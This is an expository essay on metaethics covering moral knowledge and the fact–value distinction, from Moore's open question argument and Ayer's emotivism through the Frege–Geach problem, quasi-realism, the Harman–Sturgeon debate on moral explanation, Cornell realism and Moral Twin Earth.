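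Thick concepts show that people often rely on values when they decide how to describe the facts, but not that the description entails the evaluation. Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, also rejects the distinction, but he thinks this argument against it is too good to be true, because it starts only from the fact that we have and use such concepts.

### The values that scientists use

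Putnam's second argument is that science depends on values. Suppose a toxicologist finds a large amount of morphine in a dead man's blood. She could conclude that the morphine killed him, or that he died of an undetectable poison with exactly the same effects. The evidence fits both explanations, but she prefers the simpler one. Putnam says that when scientists call a hypothesis simple, coherent or plausible, they are making value judgements about what one ought to believe. Carnap spent years trying to replace these judgements with an algorithm for choosing between hypotheses, without success.

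Putnam, following Roderick Firth, argued that we can't tell which theories have turned out to be true without relying on values such as simplicity. So if we say that scientists prefer simple theories only because these have usually turned out to be true, we are already relying on the preference we are trying to justify. In the same way, a man who trusted only his priest would check the priest's record by asking the priest. Putnam accepted that the justification for science was circular but thought it was good enough, and he did not conclude that science is no better than the priest.

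If Putnam is right, a sceptic can't dismiss moral knowledge just because it depends on values, since the toxicologist's knowledge does too. But the sceptic may reply that simplicity and coherence help us describe the world correctly, whereas justice and compassion seem to have a different purpose. Putnam agreed that their purposes differ, but denied that only descriptions can be objective. He said that mathematicians get things right and wrong even though no mathematical objects act on us or on anything else. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that objective truth always requires objects, but it does not show that there are moral truths.

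People also agree more about the values scientists use than about moral values. Two toxicologists who disagree about a death will usually agree about what further evidence would settle it, while people who disagree about capital punishment often have no such agreement. Putnam's argument therefore removes one objection to moral knowledge but does not give us any. Some philosophers extend the argument, claiming that a duty to follow the evidence would be just as odd as a moral duty.

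### Knowing that an act was cruel

Suppose a nurse sees a colleague withhold morphine from a patient because the patient complained about the food. She knows this was cruel. If Putnam is right, she also knows it was bad in at least one way, and she learned this by noticing what her colleague did and understanding why. On Hare's account, she knows her colleague made the patient suffer on purpose, and she disapproves of it. On Väyrynen's, she knows the act was cruel but must know something more to know that it was bad.

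The example of "lewd" seems to support Väyrynen. A person can be an expert on what is lewd and still be wrong to think that lewd things are bad. So the nurse has moral knowledge only if she also knows that it is bad to make a patient suffer for complaining. Most people would say that she does know this, and they are probably as sure of it as of anything else about the case. But she can't have learned it just by learning what "cruel" means. Knowing that such acts are bad also doesn't settle every moral question about them, because an act can be bad in one way and still be right on balance.

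Williams thought that people could have ethical knowledge through thick concepts, but that "reflection can destroy knowledge" of this kind. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members share the same thick concepts and never ask whether those concepts are good ones to have. They apply a word like "chaste" carefully and can correct one another's mistakes, so Williams was willing to say that they know who is chaste. Then one of them begins to wonder whether chastity is worth caring about. To ask this, she needs a thin concept such as good, and her answer may lead her to give up the old way of life. If she loses the concept of chastity too, she no longer knows who is chaste.

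The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she may not have to lose the concept. She might keep it but stop using it to judge people. A man who has lost his faith can still tell which remarks are blasphemous. He no longer believes blasphemy is bad, but if it never was, he has not lost any knowledge by changing his mind.

Williams also denied that claims about cruelty belong to what he called the absolute conception of the world, a description that does not depend on any particular point of view. But Putnam notes that, for Williams, "grass is green" does not belong to it either, and "Peter is cruel" can be true in the same sense. The nurse's knowledge of cruelty would then be no worse than her knowledge of colours, provided she can still mind cruelty after reflecting on why she minds it. Most people who have reflected on cruelty still mind it, though many who have reflected on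 chastity no longer care about it.

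## Stolen money: Moore, Ayer and whether moral claims can be tested

Someone who knows that an act was cruel can conclude that it was bad only if she also knows that cruelty is bad. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) argues that she could not learn this from a definition, because good is a simple property. We can define a horse by listing its parts, but good has no parts.

In his first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore compared good with yellow. Physicists can say what kind of light makes things look yellow, but that isn't what people mean by "yellow", and nobody would have looked for it without first noticing the colour. Moore allowed that all good things might share some other property, such as being pleasant, and thought ethics should try to find out. But he believed that philosophers who found such a property usually mistook it for goodness itself, a mistake he called the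 naturalistic fallacy.

His argument that it is a mistake is now called the open question argument:

1. Suppose that "good" means "pleasant".
2. Then to ask whether pleasure is good is to ask whether pleasure is pleasant.
3. But these are different questions. A person can seriously doubt that pleasure is good, and nobody can doubt that it is pleasant.
4. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
5. The same test defeats any other definition.
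6. So either "good" is indefinable or it means nothing, and it means something, since everyone understands the question "Is this good?"

Moore also applied the test to a subtler definition, that the good is what we desire to desire. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish he didn't, so this definition does not make smoking good for him. But he can still ask whether it is good to have the desires he wishes he had.

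Moore himself had defined what we ought to do as what will produce the most good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005), Bertrand Russell pointed out that this definition fails the same test, and Moore gave it up.

### An identity that nobody could see

Step 5 is the weakest, because Moore could test only the definitions he had thought of. Step 3 is also open to doubt, because a correct definition can be new to people who already use the word. Most children can pick out circles before they learn that every point on a circle is equally far from its centre, and a child might wonder whether this is true of all circles. Perhaps "good" has a definition that we would also doubt at first. Moore's defenders reply that once we accept a correct definition, we see that it only spells out what we meant, and that we never see "pleasure is good" this way,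 however long we think about it.

According to the best-known reply to Moore, even if he is right about the meaning of "good", nothing follows about what goodness is. Just as water turned out to be H2O, goodness might turn out to be pleasantness, or some more complicated natural property, even if no one could discover this by thinking about the words.

Some philosophers answer that "good" does not work like "water". Derek Parfit argued that the concept of water has a gap. Water is whatever stuff explains how the contents of lakes and rivers behave, and chemists filled the gap by finding out which stuff that is. Parfit thought the concept of goodness has no such gap.

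Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons asked what would happen if "good" worked like "water". They imagined a planet where a different natural property plays the role that goodness plays here. A visitor from that planet who denied that an act was good would not be contradicting our claim that it was, because we would be talking about different properties. Yet we would surely think we disagreed. A naturalist can say that this impression is mistaken, but she then has to explain why it is so strong.

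Philosophers still disagree about whether these answers work. If they fail, Moore has shown only that nobody can settle what is good by consulting a definition, which is much weaker than his claim that goodness is a non-natural property.

### What Moore thought we know directly

Moore held that we know by intuition which things are good in themselves, though he did not think intuitions are infallible. He called it obvious that the greatest goods are the appreciation of beauty and the love of other people.

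Moore said that intuitionism was mistaken in holding that we know our duties by intuition, because whether an act is right depends on all its effects, and nobody can intuit those. Suppose a man steals some money. To know that he acted wrongly, we would have to use ordinary evidence to work out what the theft led to and what would have happened otherwise, and then judge how good each outcome was. Only that last step requires intuition, but without it, on Moore's view, no amount of evidence about the money would show that anyone had done wrong.

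### Ayer's third option

A. J. Ayer was 24 when he wrote *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), which made him the leading English logical positivist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, he saw himself as continuing the empiricism of Locke and Hume. His verification principle was that a sentence states something only if it is true or false merely by the meaning of its words, or if observation could count for or against it. Statements of value looked like an exception, so in the book's sixth chapter Ayer set out to show that each of them either is an ordinary empirical statement or states nothing.

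Ayer would have liked the naturalists to be right, since their definitions would have turned ethics into psychology or sociology. But he thought their definitions did not match what people mean. If "right" meant "generally approved of", it would be a contradiction to say that some generally approved acts are not right, and it isn't. People also don't contradict themselves when they say that they sometimes approve of what is bad, or that it is sometimes wrong to do what would cause the greatest happiness. This is close to Moore's argument. Ayer had read *Principia Ethica* as a teenager, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two Arguments for Emotivism* traces his main case for emotivism, the view that moral judgements express feelings, largely to Moore.

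Ayer then criticized the intuitionists. What seems certain to one person may seem doubtful or false to another, and each may insist that he simply knows. When two people disagree about an empirical matter, they can look for an observation that would decide it. Intuitionists hold that no observation can decide a moral disagreement. Ayer argued that this makes moral claims unverifiable on their account, so by his principle the claims would have no factual content.

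Ayer agreed with Moore that nobody can define "wrong" in factual terms, but he thought this was because the word does not stand for anything. In his view, if I tell a man, "You acted wrongly in stealing that money," I state no more than if I had said, "You stole that money," in a tone of horror. If I say that stealing money is wrong, I state nothing, and I might as well have written "Stealing money!!" Ayer thought that moral words also serve to influence people. "It is your duty to tell the truth" comes close to a command, "You ought to tell the truth" is a weaker one, and "It is good to tell the truth" is hardly more than a suggestion.

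Ayer's example was not ideal, because "steal" itself seems to be a thick word. A man who had every right to the money did not steal it. But Ayer could have said "You took money that legally belonged to her, without her permission" in the same tone of horror.

Ayer thought that moral judgements express feelings rather than report them, so Thomas Reid's objection that they would be remarks about the speaker does not apply to him. He also differs from the error theorist, who thinks that "stealing is wrong" is false. For Ayer it is neither true nor false, like a cry of pain, so a thief who says that he did nothing wrong is neither mistaken nor right.

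Ayer concluded that ethics, as a branch of knowledge, is only a part of psychology and sociology. In his view, all there is to find out is what people condemn and why.

### A quarrel over two hundred pounds

Moore had objected, much as Reid did, that if moral judgements only reported feelings, two people who argued about whether thrift is a virtue would not really be disagreeing. Ayer saw that his own theory had a similar result and accepted it. He claimed that whenever people seem to argue about values, they are really arguing about the facts, in the hope that someone who sees the facts as they do will come to feel as they do.

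Suppose two sisters, Ruth and Clare, discover that their brother has taken two hundred pounds from their father's desk. Ruth says this was wrong, and Clare says it wasn't, because their father owed him the money. Ruth then finds a bank statement showing that their father repaid the debt in March, and Clare changes her mind. Many family quarrels go like this, and Ayer's account fits them well.

Now suppose there was no debt, and both sisters know it. Their brother took the money to pay a friend's rent, and their father is rich and will never miss it. Ruth still condemns him and Clare still doesn't. Ayer would say that they can argue no further, and that if Ruth calls Clare's moral sense undeveloped, this is only abuse.

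The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson, another emotivist, thought people in this position still disagree, because their attitudes conflict. Ruth wants their brother to give the money back and Clare wants him to keep it, and they can't both have what they want. Late in life, Moore conceded that Stevenson's view had as good a claim to be true as his own. He soon withdrew this and said he couldn't imagine what had made him say it.

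But Ruth and Clare may have more to argue about than Ayer allowed. Ruth says it is always wrong to take things without permission. Clare asks her about a man who grabs a stranger's rope to save a drowning child. Ruth agrees he does nothing wrong, and gives up her principle. She has learned nothing new about her brother or about rescues. Ayer accepted that people can argue about whether someone's moral views are consistent, and he could say Clare has done this. But Ruth would have been just as consistent if she had kept her principle and condemned the rescuer. She thinks that would have been the wrong choice, and that her principle was mistaken.

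Ayer would have to say that she is now expressing a feeling about her old principle. He would also have to explain what makes two feelings inconsistent, since a person can both like and dislike her job without making a logical mistake.

### Whether the principle can do its work

Even if nothing could decide between Ruth's intuition and Clare's, that would show at most that neither of them knows whether their brother did wrong. Ayer needs the verification principle to draw the further conclusion that there is nothing to know.

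The principle seems to fail its own test. It is not true by the ordinary meaning of "meaningful", and no observation counts for it. If it is a hypothesis about which sentences people understand, it looks false, since most people think they understand "God is merciful". Ayer might instead offer it as a definition or a proposal about how to use the word, but an intuitionist can reply that this is not how we use it. Ayer had made the same objection to utilitarians. He allowed that they could propose a new language in which "right" means "causing the most happiness", and objected only that it is not the language we speak.

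The principle also has trouble because people rarely test a statement by itself, as W. V. Quine later stressed. To check whether a dose was lethal, a toxicologist relies on other statements about her instruments and about how the body breaks down morphine. Ayer allowed for this when he discussed religion at the end of his chapter, saying that an empirical hypothesis, combined with others, must let us deduce some experience that does not follow from the others alone. But if we combine "stealing is wrong" with "people usually feel guilty after doing what is wrong", we can deduce that people usually feel guilty after stealing. We can check this, and it does not follow from the second statement alone.

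Ayer could object that the second statement is not empirical, because it contains the word "wrong". But the statements that physicists use to connect electrons with their observations contain the word "electron", and he did not want to rule out physics. He might do better with a different argument, that electrons help to explain what physicists observe while wrongness explains nothing.

This test is so loose that it also counts nonsense as meaningful. Any meaningless sentence, combined with the premise that if it is true, grass is green, entails that grass is green, which neither entails alone. Ayer tried to state the principle precisely in his introduction to the second edition, as the article *Ayer, Alfred Jules (1910–1989)* describes, but the logician Alonzo Church soon showed that the new version also counted almost every sentence as meaningful. No later version has won general acceptance.

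However, Ayer's question to the intuitionists does not depend on the principle. Moore admitted that an intuition can be false, so he needs to explain how we could tell when one is. Emotivism does not depend on the principle either, since a philosopher can reach emotivism through the argument from motivation. She can then also explain why Moore's questions stay open. If calling something good partly commits a person to pursuing it, no description of the thing will mean the same as calling it good.

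### Getting your brother to steal

In the 1960s, Peter Geach and John Searle each raised an objection that applies to emotivism with or without the verification principle. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, used an example about tormenting a cat, but stealing will do as well:

- If stealing is wrong, getting your brother to steal is wrong.
- Stealing is wrong.
- Therefore, getting your brother to steal is wrong.

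This argument is obviously valid. Ayer can explain the second premise, in which the speaker expresses disapproval of stealing. But a father could accept the first premise before he had made up his mind about stealing, so he need not express any disapproval of it when he says "if stealing is wrong". If the words "stealing is wrong" get their meaning from the disapproval they express, they must mean something else after "if".

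In that case the argument would have the same flaw as this one: if Tom is at the bank, he can cash a cheque; Tom is at the bank, fishing; so he can cash a cheque. "Bank" means a financial institution in the first premise and a riverside in the second. The argument about stealing has no such flaw, so "wrong" must mean the same throughout.

Geach credited the point to the logician Gottlob Frege, who had noticed that a thought has the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. Philosophers therefore call this the Frege–Geach problem. Geach accepted that a person who calls stealing wrong condemns it, but denied that they do this instead of saying something true or false about it. In the interview *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy*, Blackburn remembers emotivists as very much on the retreat after Geach's paper.

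R. M. Hare replied that everyone has to explain how the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts. Schroeder (2008) explains in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* that Hare's model was a sentence such as "this is not green". Someone who says this is not calling the thing green, yet "green" has its usual meaning, because "not" acts on the meaning of "this is green". "If" and "not" might act on attitudes in a similar way. But a noncognitivist then has to say what attitude results, and why it makes the right arguments valid.

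Simon Blackburn suggested that someone who accepts the first premise disapproves of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of stealing but not of getting one's brother to steal. If she accepts both premises but not the conclusion, she has the combination she disapproves of. Mark van Roojen showed in 1996 that this account also counts some invalid arguments as valid. If the first premise were replaced with "It is wrong to disapprove of stealing without disapproving of getting your brother to steal," it would express the same attitude on Blackburn's account, so the argument should still be valid. It isn't, because a person might think that everyone ought to have both attitudes, since this keeps families honest, and still think that getting a brother to steal is sometimes harmless. She may be at odds with herself if she lacks an attitude she thinks everyone should have, but like a man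 who steals while thinking it wrong, she does not contradict herself.

Noncognitivists have difficulty explaining even the word "not". Jon may have no opinion about whether stealing is wrong, he may think that it is not wrong, or he may think that not stealing is wrong. If thinking something wrong is just disapproving of it, then in the first case Jon does not disapprove of stealing, and in the third he disapproves of not stealing. But describing the second case requires another attitude, perhaps tolerance. Schroeder objects that noncognitivists assume that tolerating stealing is inconsistent with disapproving of it, when this is what they have to explain.

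### Gibbard's norms

Allan Gibbard's norm-expressivism, set out in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), begins from a more complicated attitude than Ayer's. On this view, roughly, someone who calls an act wrong expresses acceptance of norms under which it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him. Ruth can accept such norms without feeling angry at the time.

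Gibbard then describes a judgement by what it rules out among all possible combinations of a way the world might be and a complete set of norms. The judgement that the money is gone rules out the combinations in which it is still in the desk, and the judgement that stealing is wrong rules out those whose norms permit stealing.

A set of norms may forbid both stealing and getting one's brother to steal, only one of them, or neither. The argument's first premise rules out norms that forbid stealing but permit getting one's brother to steal. The second rules out norms that permit stealing. Only norms that forbid both are left, so anyone who accepts both premises has already ruled out every set of norms that the conclusion rules out.

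This also works for sentences that mix facts with values, such as Prior's sentence about tea and New Zealanders. But it relies on the idea that ruling out a norm conflicts with accepting it in the way that contradictory beliefs conflict. Gibbard points out that states other than belief can conflict in this way. Someone who intends to be in London at noon and also intends to be in Paris then has made much the same mistake as someone who believes he will be in both. Gibbard thinks that everybody has to take some conflict of this kind for granted. Critics answer, as Schroeder mentions, that an ordinary theory of meaning needs only one attitude, belief, with different contents, while noncognitivists keep having to add new attitudes. This is a real disadvantage, though it doesn't prove that noncognitivism is false.

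### How a quasi-realist can talk of knowledge

Blackburn calls his position quasi-realism. He starts from attitudes, as Ayer did, but tries to justify saying nearly everything that a realist says. On his view, "It is true that stealing is wrong" means no more than "Stealing is wrong", so anyone prepared to say the second may also say the first, whereas Ayer thought that no moral judgement was true. A quasi-realist who calls moral judgements true still faces the Frege–Geach problem of explaining what "stealing is wrong" means after "if".

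He also has to make sense of moral mistakes. When Clare wonders whether she is wrong about her brother, on the standard account she fears that her judgement would not survive an improvement in her situation, such as knowing more or thinking more calmly. *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley 2018) describes a debate over this account that began with Andy Egan in 2007. Egan objected that Clare can suppose that Ruth has a view which would survive every such improvement and is still mistaken, but she cannot suppose this about herself. It would be odd if Clare alone were guaranteed not to be mistaken in this way.

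A quasi-realist can use these ideas to say that Ruth knows that stealing is wrong. She accepts this firmly enough for us to call it a belief, and we call the belief true because we condemn stealing too. We also approve of how she came to believe it and don't expect any improvement to overturn it. Gibbard later made the similar proposal that crediting a person with knowledge partly involves planning to rely on her judgement. Blackburn has sometimes been more cautious. Lacewing (2016) quotes him as saying that ethical knowledge, if it exists, is more a matter of "knowing how to act" than of knowing that anything is the case.

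A realist will feel that something is missing, because he wanted Ruth's judgement to be a response to the wrongness of stealing, just as her belief about the bank statement is a response to the statement. The quasi-realist may say that it is, meaning only that Ruth responds to the features of theft that make it wrong. But if he agrees to every such claim, it becomes hard to say how he differs from a realist. Schwarz discusses this puzzle, which the philosopher David Lewis had taken up earlier, and points out that Ayer did not face it because he openly denied what realists say.

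A common answer is that the two sides differ in how they explain moral thinking. To explain what it is for Clare to believe that the money is gone, we have to mention the money. Blackburn and Gibbard think we can explain what it is for her to judge the theft wrong without mentioning moral facts, by describing her attitudes and their use in living with other people. If they are right, values differ from facts in what our judgements about them do for us, not in whether we can know them.

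The logical gap remains on this view. Even if Ruth and Clare learn everything about how the world is, they will not have ruled out any set of norms. Each may then claim to know what the other denies. A bystander could decide which of them knows only by making a moral judgement of his own, since on this account calling one of them right about the theft is taking a side.

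## The burning cat: whether moral facts explain what we observe

The verification principle could not separate "wrong" from "electron", since nobody can directly see either wrongness or an electron. In *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman tried another way, asking whether we ever need moral facts to explain what we observe, as physicists need particles.

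Harman agreed that people test moral principles with thought experiments. The principle that it is always better to save five people than one seems right when a doctor in an emergency room can save either one badly injured patient or five others. But suppose five patients each need a different organ, and the doctor could save them all by cutting up a healthy man who is in the hospital for routine tests. She surely must not do that, so the principle fails. Physicists do thought experiments too, comparing a hypothesis with their trained sense of what would happen. But they can also test the hypothesis in a laboratory, and Harman wondered whether anyone could test a moral principle against the world in that way.

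Harman compared two observers. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible tracks, and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton." A passer-by turns a corner, sees youths pour petrol on a cat and set fire to it, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. Harman counted both judgements as observations. Both depend on what the observer already believes, as all observation does. The passer-by could not see that the youths were burning a cat unless she knew something about cats, petrol and fire.

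The two cases differ in what explains each observer's thought. The physicist's training is part of the explanation, but we also suppose that a proton went through the chamber and caused the trail. If his training could explain his thought equally well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence of one. To explain the passer-by's thought, we need only suppose that the youths were burning a cat and that her upbringing had taught her to condemn such things, so whether the burning really was wrong seems irrelevant.

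Harman considered the possibility that the youths burned the cat out of perversity, because doing so was wrong. The wrongness would then seem to explain why they did it, and so what the passer-by saw. He replied that the youths' belief that it was wrong would explain both, whether or not the belief was true.

Harman also allowed that moral principles explain something. If causing needless suffering is wrong, that may explain why it was wrong to burn the cat, but it does not explain why the passer-by thought it was wrong. In physics, by contrast, the theory explains the proton, the proton explains the trail, and the trail explains the physicist's thought.

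### What we may believe in

Harman's case against moral knowledge can be set out in three steps:

1. We have evidence for claims of a certain kind only if such claims sometimes help to explain why we observe what we observe.
2. Moral claims never help to explain this.
3. So we have no evidence for any moral claim.

The first step relies on the principle that we may believe only in what our best explanations require. This principle gives us a good reason not to believe in ghosts. But an intuitionist will reject it because she thinks some moral truths are self-evident. The principle also seems to fail its own test, since it is a claim about what we ought to believe and does not help explain any observation. Harman's defenders could restrict it to claims about what exists or happens in the world, but they would then have to explain why claims about what we ought to believe are exempt and claims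 about what we ought to do are not.

Harman himself thought the first step was too strong. We have evidence about the average American, even though the average American never explains what we observe about any particular American. We have this evidence because facts about the average American are just facts about individual Americans, combined in a certain way. So we could also have evidence for moral facts if they were reducible to facts that do explain observations.

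Colours might be like this. Scientists may one day explain colour vision entirely in terms of surfaces, light and nerves, but we would not conclude that nothing has a colour. Harman thought moral facts were different from colours. Even with such an explanation, it would be useful to say that a cloth looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue, but he thought it was never similarly useful to mention what is actually right or wrong when explaining someone's moral judgement. And nobody can say exactly how wrongness depends on natural facts, whereas we can define the average American exactly.

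Harman therefore called ethics "problematic", but Cline (2015) points out in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* that he was not a moral sceptic and that he answered his own challenge by proposing a way to reduce moral properties to descriptive ones.

### Hitler's depravity

Nicholas Sturgeon, a philosopher at Cornell University, replied in the 1980s that people often explain events by moral facts, as when they say that Hitler ordered the deaths of millions because he was morally depraved. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) also discusses Sturgeon's example of slavery. Slavery was ancient, but strong movements against it arose only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. One explanation is that slavery in the Americas was worse than earlier forms. This may be bad history, but historians take this kind of explanation seriously.

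Sturgeon proposed a test for whether an assumption is relevant to explaining a fact (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare, 2009). If the assumption is completely irrelevant, the fact would still have been true had the assumption been false, and we could have explained it just as well. But if Hitler had not been depraved, he would not have ordered those deaths, so his depravity is relevant to explaining why he did.

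The burning cat case passes this test too. Whether an act is wrong depends on its natural features, so the youths would have had to do something else for their act not to have been wrong. They might have poured water on the cat to wash it. The passer-by would then not have thought they were doing wrong.

Sturgeon argued that Harman found a contrast between physics and morality only by assuming that physics is roughly right and morality is not. If we imagine the same fire and the same pain without the wrongness, the passer-by would still have condemned the act. But Sturgeon replied that imagining this case assumes our moral beliefs are badly mistaken, since they imply that nobody can burn a cat for fun without doing wrong. If physicists were as badly mistaken about particles, someone with the same training might also think "There goes a proton" when there was no proton.

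### What the test leaves open

In a 1986 reply, Harman asked how the wrongness of burning the cat could cause the passer-by's disapproval. The wrongness surely does not affect the light that reaches her eyes. He pointed out that someone could think moral facts depend on natural facts but have no effects of their own. Such a person would agree with Sturgeon about what would have happened if Hitler had not been depraved, but would still deny that his depravity explained anything.

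Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the worry with the example of Alice, who keeps her word when it is hard. Charles comes to believe that she is good. Her keeping her word already explains his belief, so her goodness seems to explain nothing more.

Passing Sturgeon's test is not enough to show that something exists. Suppose someone believes in a god who necessarily hates cruelty. On her view, if burning the cat had not offended this god, it would not have been cruel, and the passer-by would not have condemned it. The god's displeasure therefore passes the test, but the passer-by's reaction is no evidence for the god. Sturgeon could answer that he was only testing whether moral facts would be irrelevant if there were any. This is a fair answer to someone who says that they would be, but it gives nobody a reason to start believing in moral facts.

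Sturgeon's better reply to the argument about Alice is that it would rule out too much. A man runs from a dog because he is afraid. Some state of his brain also explains why he runs, but we don't conclude that his fear explains nothing. Likewise, biologists still cite DNA in their explanations even though it consists of atoms.

But we learn something by calling the man afraid. Many different brain states can count as fear, and they tend to produce similar behaviour, so a list of brain states would leave out what they have in common. Moral facts need to be informative in the same way. Cline collects examples from Sturgeon and his allies: honesty produces trust, kindness encourages friendship, and racial oppression caused unrest in South Africa under apartheid. Brian Leiter objected that people trust someone because they perceive her as honest, whether or not she is. The obvious response is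 that they often perceive her as honest because she is. It is harder to answer his objection that calling Hitler depraved only restates what we wanted to explain.

Cline accepts that kindness encourages friendship and oppression causes unrest, but he notices that the most convincing examples use thick concepts. If Väyrynen is right that the words for these concepts have no evaluative meaning, a moral sceptic can believe in kindness and oppression without believing in moral facts. Sturgeon's allies would then have to rely on thin concepts, as in the claim that Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize. That claim is much less convincing, because her work with the poor seems to explain the prize by itself.

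Harman and Sturgeon don't resolve their disagreement because they start from different places. Harman considers someone without moral beliefs, who probably would not need any to explain what she observes. Sturgeon's example is someone who already has moral beliefs, and she would not conclude that they explain nothing. The case for protons is stronger because physicists once did not believe in them and came to do so through experiments. To make as strong a case, a moral realist would have to show that moral facts are natural facts that we have independent reason to believe in.

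### What is good for Lonnie

Richard Boyd, Sturgeon's colleague at Cornell, tried to show this. In *Science, Ethics and Observation*, Lenman (2013) describes Boyd's essay as the classic manifesto of what philosophers now call Cornell realism.

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) compared goodness with health. No short definition captures health, which is a cluster of properties that usually occur together because they support one another or have common causes. A person may have some of them and lack others, and there may be no answer to whether he is healthier than his neighbour. Doctors can still discover what makes people healthy.

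Boyd thought that goodness was also a cluster. People need food and medical care, but also love, friendship, control over their lives and probably art. When people satisfy these needs in moderation, satisfying one tends to help satisfy the others. Mutual respect, education and democracy also tend to help. Actions and policies are good to the extent that they promote this cluster. We find out which needs belong in it empirically, by observing ourselves and other people, partly through sympathy. Boyd regarded the first democracies as experiments, without which people could not have understood how peculiar slavery was.

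Peter Railton (1986) developed a similar view in more detail in *Moral Realism*. He said that we have reason to believe in a fact if it is independent of what we think about it and can influence what we think and do. He began with what is good for one person.

Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels miserable abroad. He is homesick and craves a glass of milk. But he is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is fully rational and knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton concludes that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts about his body and circumstances that Lonnie-Plus would take into account.

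This fact helps to explain why another traveller, Tad, who is in the same condition but drinks clear fluids, recovers while Lonnie remains listless. We can explain the difference by saying that Tad, unlike Lonnie, wanted what was good for him. Saying only that Tad believed clear fluids were good for him would not be enough, because Lonnie may have been just as sure that milk was good for him.

The fact can also change what Lonnie wants. Suppose he drinks the milk and feels worse, then buys a bottle of 7-Up because he recognises the sign. He feels better, so he buys more. After several such trips, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he feels ill abroad. He has learned what is good for him by trial and error, perhaps without being able to put it into words.

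Railton extended this account to morality by proposing that an act or practice is morally right to the extent that people would rationally approve of it if they knew all the facts and counted everyone's interests equally. A society that neglects a group's interests is likely to produce discontent, even if everyone in it thinks the society is just. That discontent may lead the group to demand better treatment, which can bring the society closer to what is right, much as Lonnie came to want clear drinks.

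Railton admitted that this process is unreliable. Slavery in the Americas, for example, lasted for hundreds of years. A group may be too weak or scattered to protest, and future generations can't protest at all. He expected moral learning to work best where people have similar interests and can easily harm one another, which would explain why rules against theft and violence are so widespread.

His account also has to deal with the man in Room 306. If we count everyone's interests equally and satisfy them as far as possible, it seems the doctor should cut him up. Railton could answer that a practice of killing healthy patients would frighten people away from hospitals and do more harm than good. This may be true, but it does not seem to be the main reason she must spare him.

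A sceptic can grant everything Railton says about Lonnie and social unrest and still ask whether it is wrong to neglect people's interests. Railton accepted that no proof could close this question. He was recommending a definition, and thought we should judge it by whether it makes sense of how we use moral words and helps us explain things. On his account, the passer-by can know that burning the cat is wrong when she sees it burn, provided that experience has taught her, or the people who brought her up, what happens when people treat others' suffering as entertainment. Railton's account is about human interests, so we would have to extend it to cover the cat's.

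### Moral Twin Earth

Boyd also had to explain why the word "good" refers to his cluster of needs. He answered that the cluster has influenced how people use the word, just as H2O influenced how people used "water" long before anyone knew chemistry.

Horgan and Timmons object to this answer with an imaginary planet, Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants resemble us but are more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy. As a result, their use of moral words depends on whether people follow certain strict rules rather than on whether they satisfy human needs. Suppose a visitor from this planet hears a nurse lie to comfort a dying man. We call the lie right, and the visitor calls it wrong. On Boyd's theory, the visitor's moral words and ours refer to different properties, so both judgments may be true.

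If he came from a planet whose lakes contained some other clear liquid, which its inhabitants called "water", he might deny that water is H2O. We would soon realise that we were talking about different liquids and stop arguing, but we would continue to argue about the lie.

One naturalist answer is to accept that we and the visitor are not contradicting each other. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses a similar objection to Boyd by Sharon Street, and Timothy Williamson's 2025 reply to it. Williamson saw no reason why two communities that do not disagree could not both be stating mind-independent truths. Boyd had already said that each would be studying something independent of its own beliefs. This answer preserves mind-independent truths, but it does not tell us whether to be guided by what is right in our sense or in the visitor's. Street thought there was no independent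 standard for deciding whose sense is better.

A naturalist can also agree with Stevenson that people may disagree because they want incompatible things. We want the nurse to comfort the man, and the visitor wants her to tell him the truth. This explains why we would go on arguing even if our words referred to different properties. But noncognitivists explain moral disagreement on Earth in the same way. A naturalist who accepts this explanation of our disagreement with the visitor therefore needs another reason to think that we and our neighbours disagree about a fact.

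Janice Dowell questions whether our reactions to the story are evidence. English speakers are good judges of how English words work, but nobody speaks the visitor's language, and we are not competent to say what his words mean just because they sound like ours. She may be right, but the same doubt would arise about the imaginary planet with a different liquid in its lakes, which many naturalists relied on to support their theory of "water".

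If Horgan and Timmons are right, Boyd's account of how "good" gets its meaning is mistaken. But goodness could still be a natural property, and people could still know what is good, for example that Lonnie would be better off with clear fluids.

### Feelings of obligation

Boyd and Railton drew on Quine's point that people rarely test a statement by itself, but Quine did not think this helped ethics much. In an essay from the late 1970s, he wrote of the "methodological infirmity" of ethics compared with science. A physicist who predicts an eclipse can wait to see whether it happens, and nothing she believes will make it happen. We can observe what a person does, but we can judge whether it was right only by the moral standards we were hoping to test. Quine concluded that moral beliefs can at best fit together, whereas scientific theories also have to fit what we observe.

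Morton White, Quine's former colleague at Harvard, thought Quine had left something out, and argued in *What Is and What Ought to Be Done* (1981) that our moral and factual beliefs form a single body, which has to fit our feelings of obligation as well as what we see and hear. In his example, someone believes that it is always wrong to take the life of a human being and that a living fetus is a human being. These beliefs imply that a woman who has an abortion does wrong. If he considers a particular case and does not feel that the woman ought to have acted differently, he has to change his beliefs. He may give up either the moral principle or the claim that a living fetus is a human being. A feeling can therefore lead him to revise a belief that looked purely factual.

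It is risky to settle a factual question by feelings of obligation, since a man who feels no obligation towards foreigners might decide that they are not human beings. White can reply that this belief would fit badly with everything else the man knows about foreigners. But then his other beliefs do much to settle the question, and his feelings have only a limited influence.

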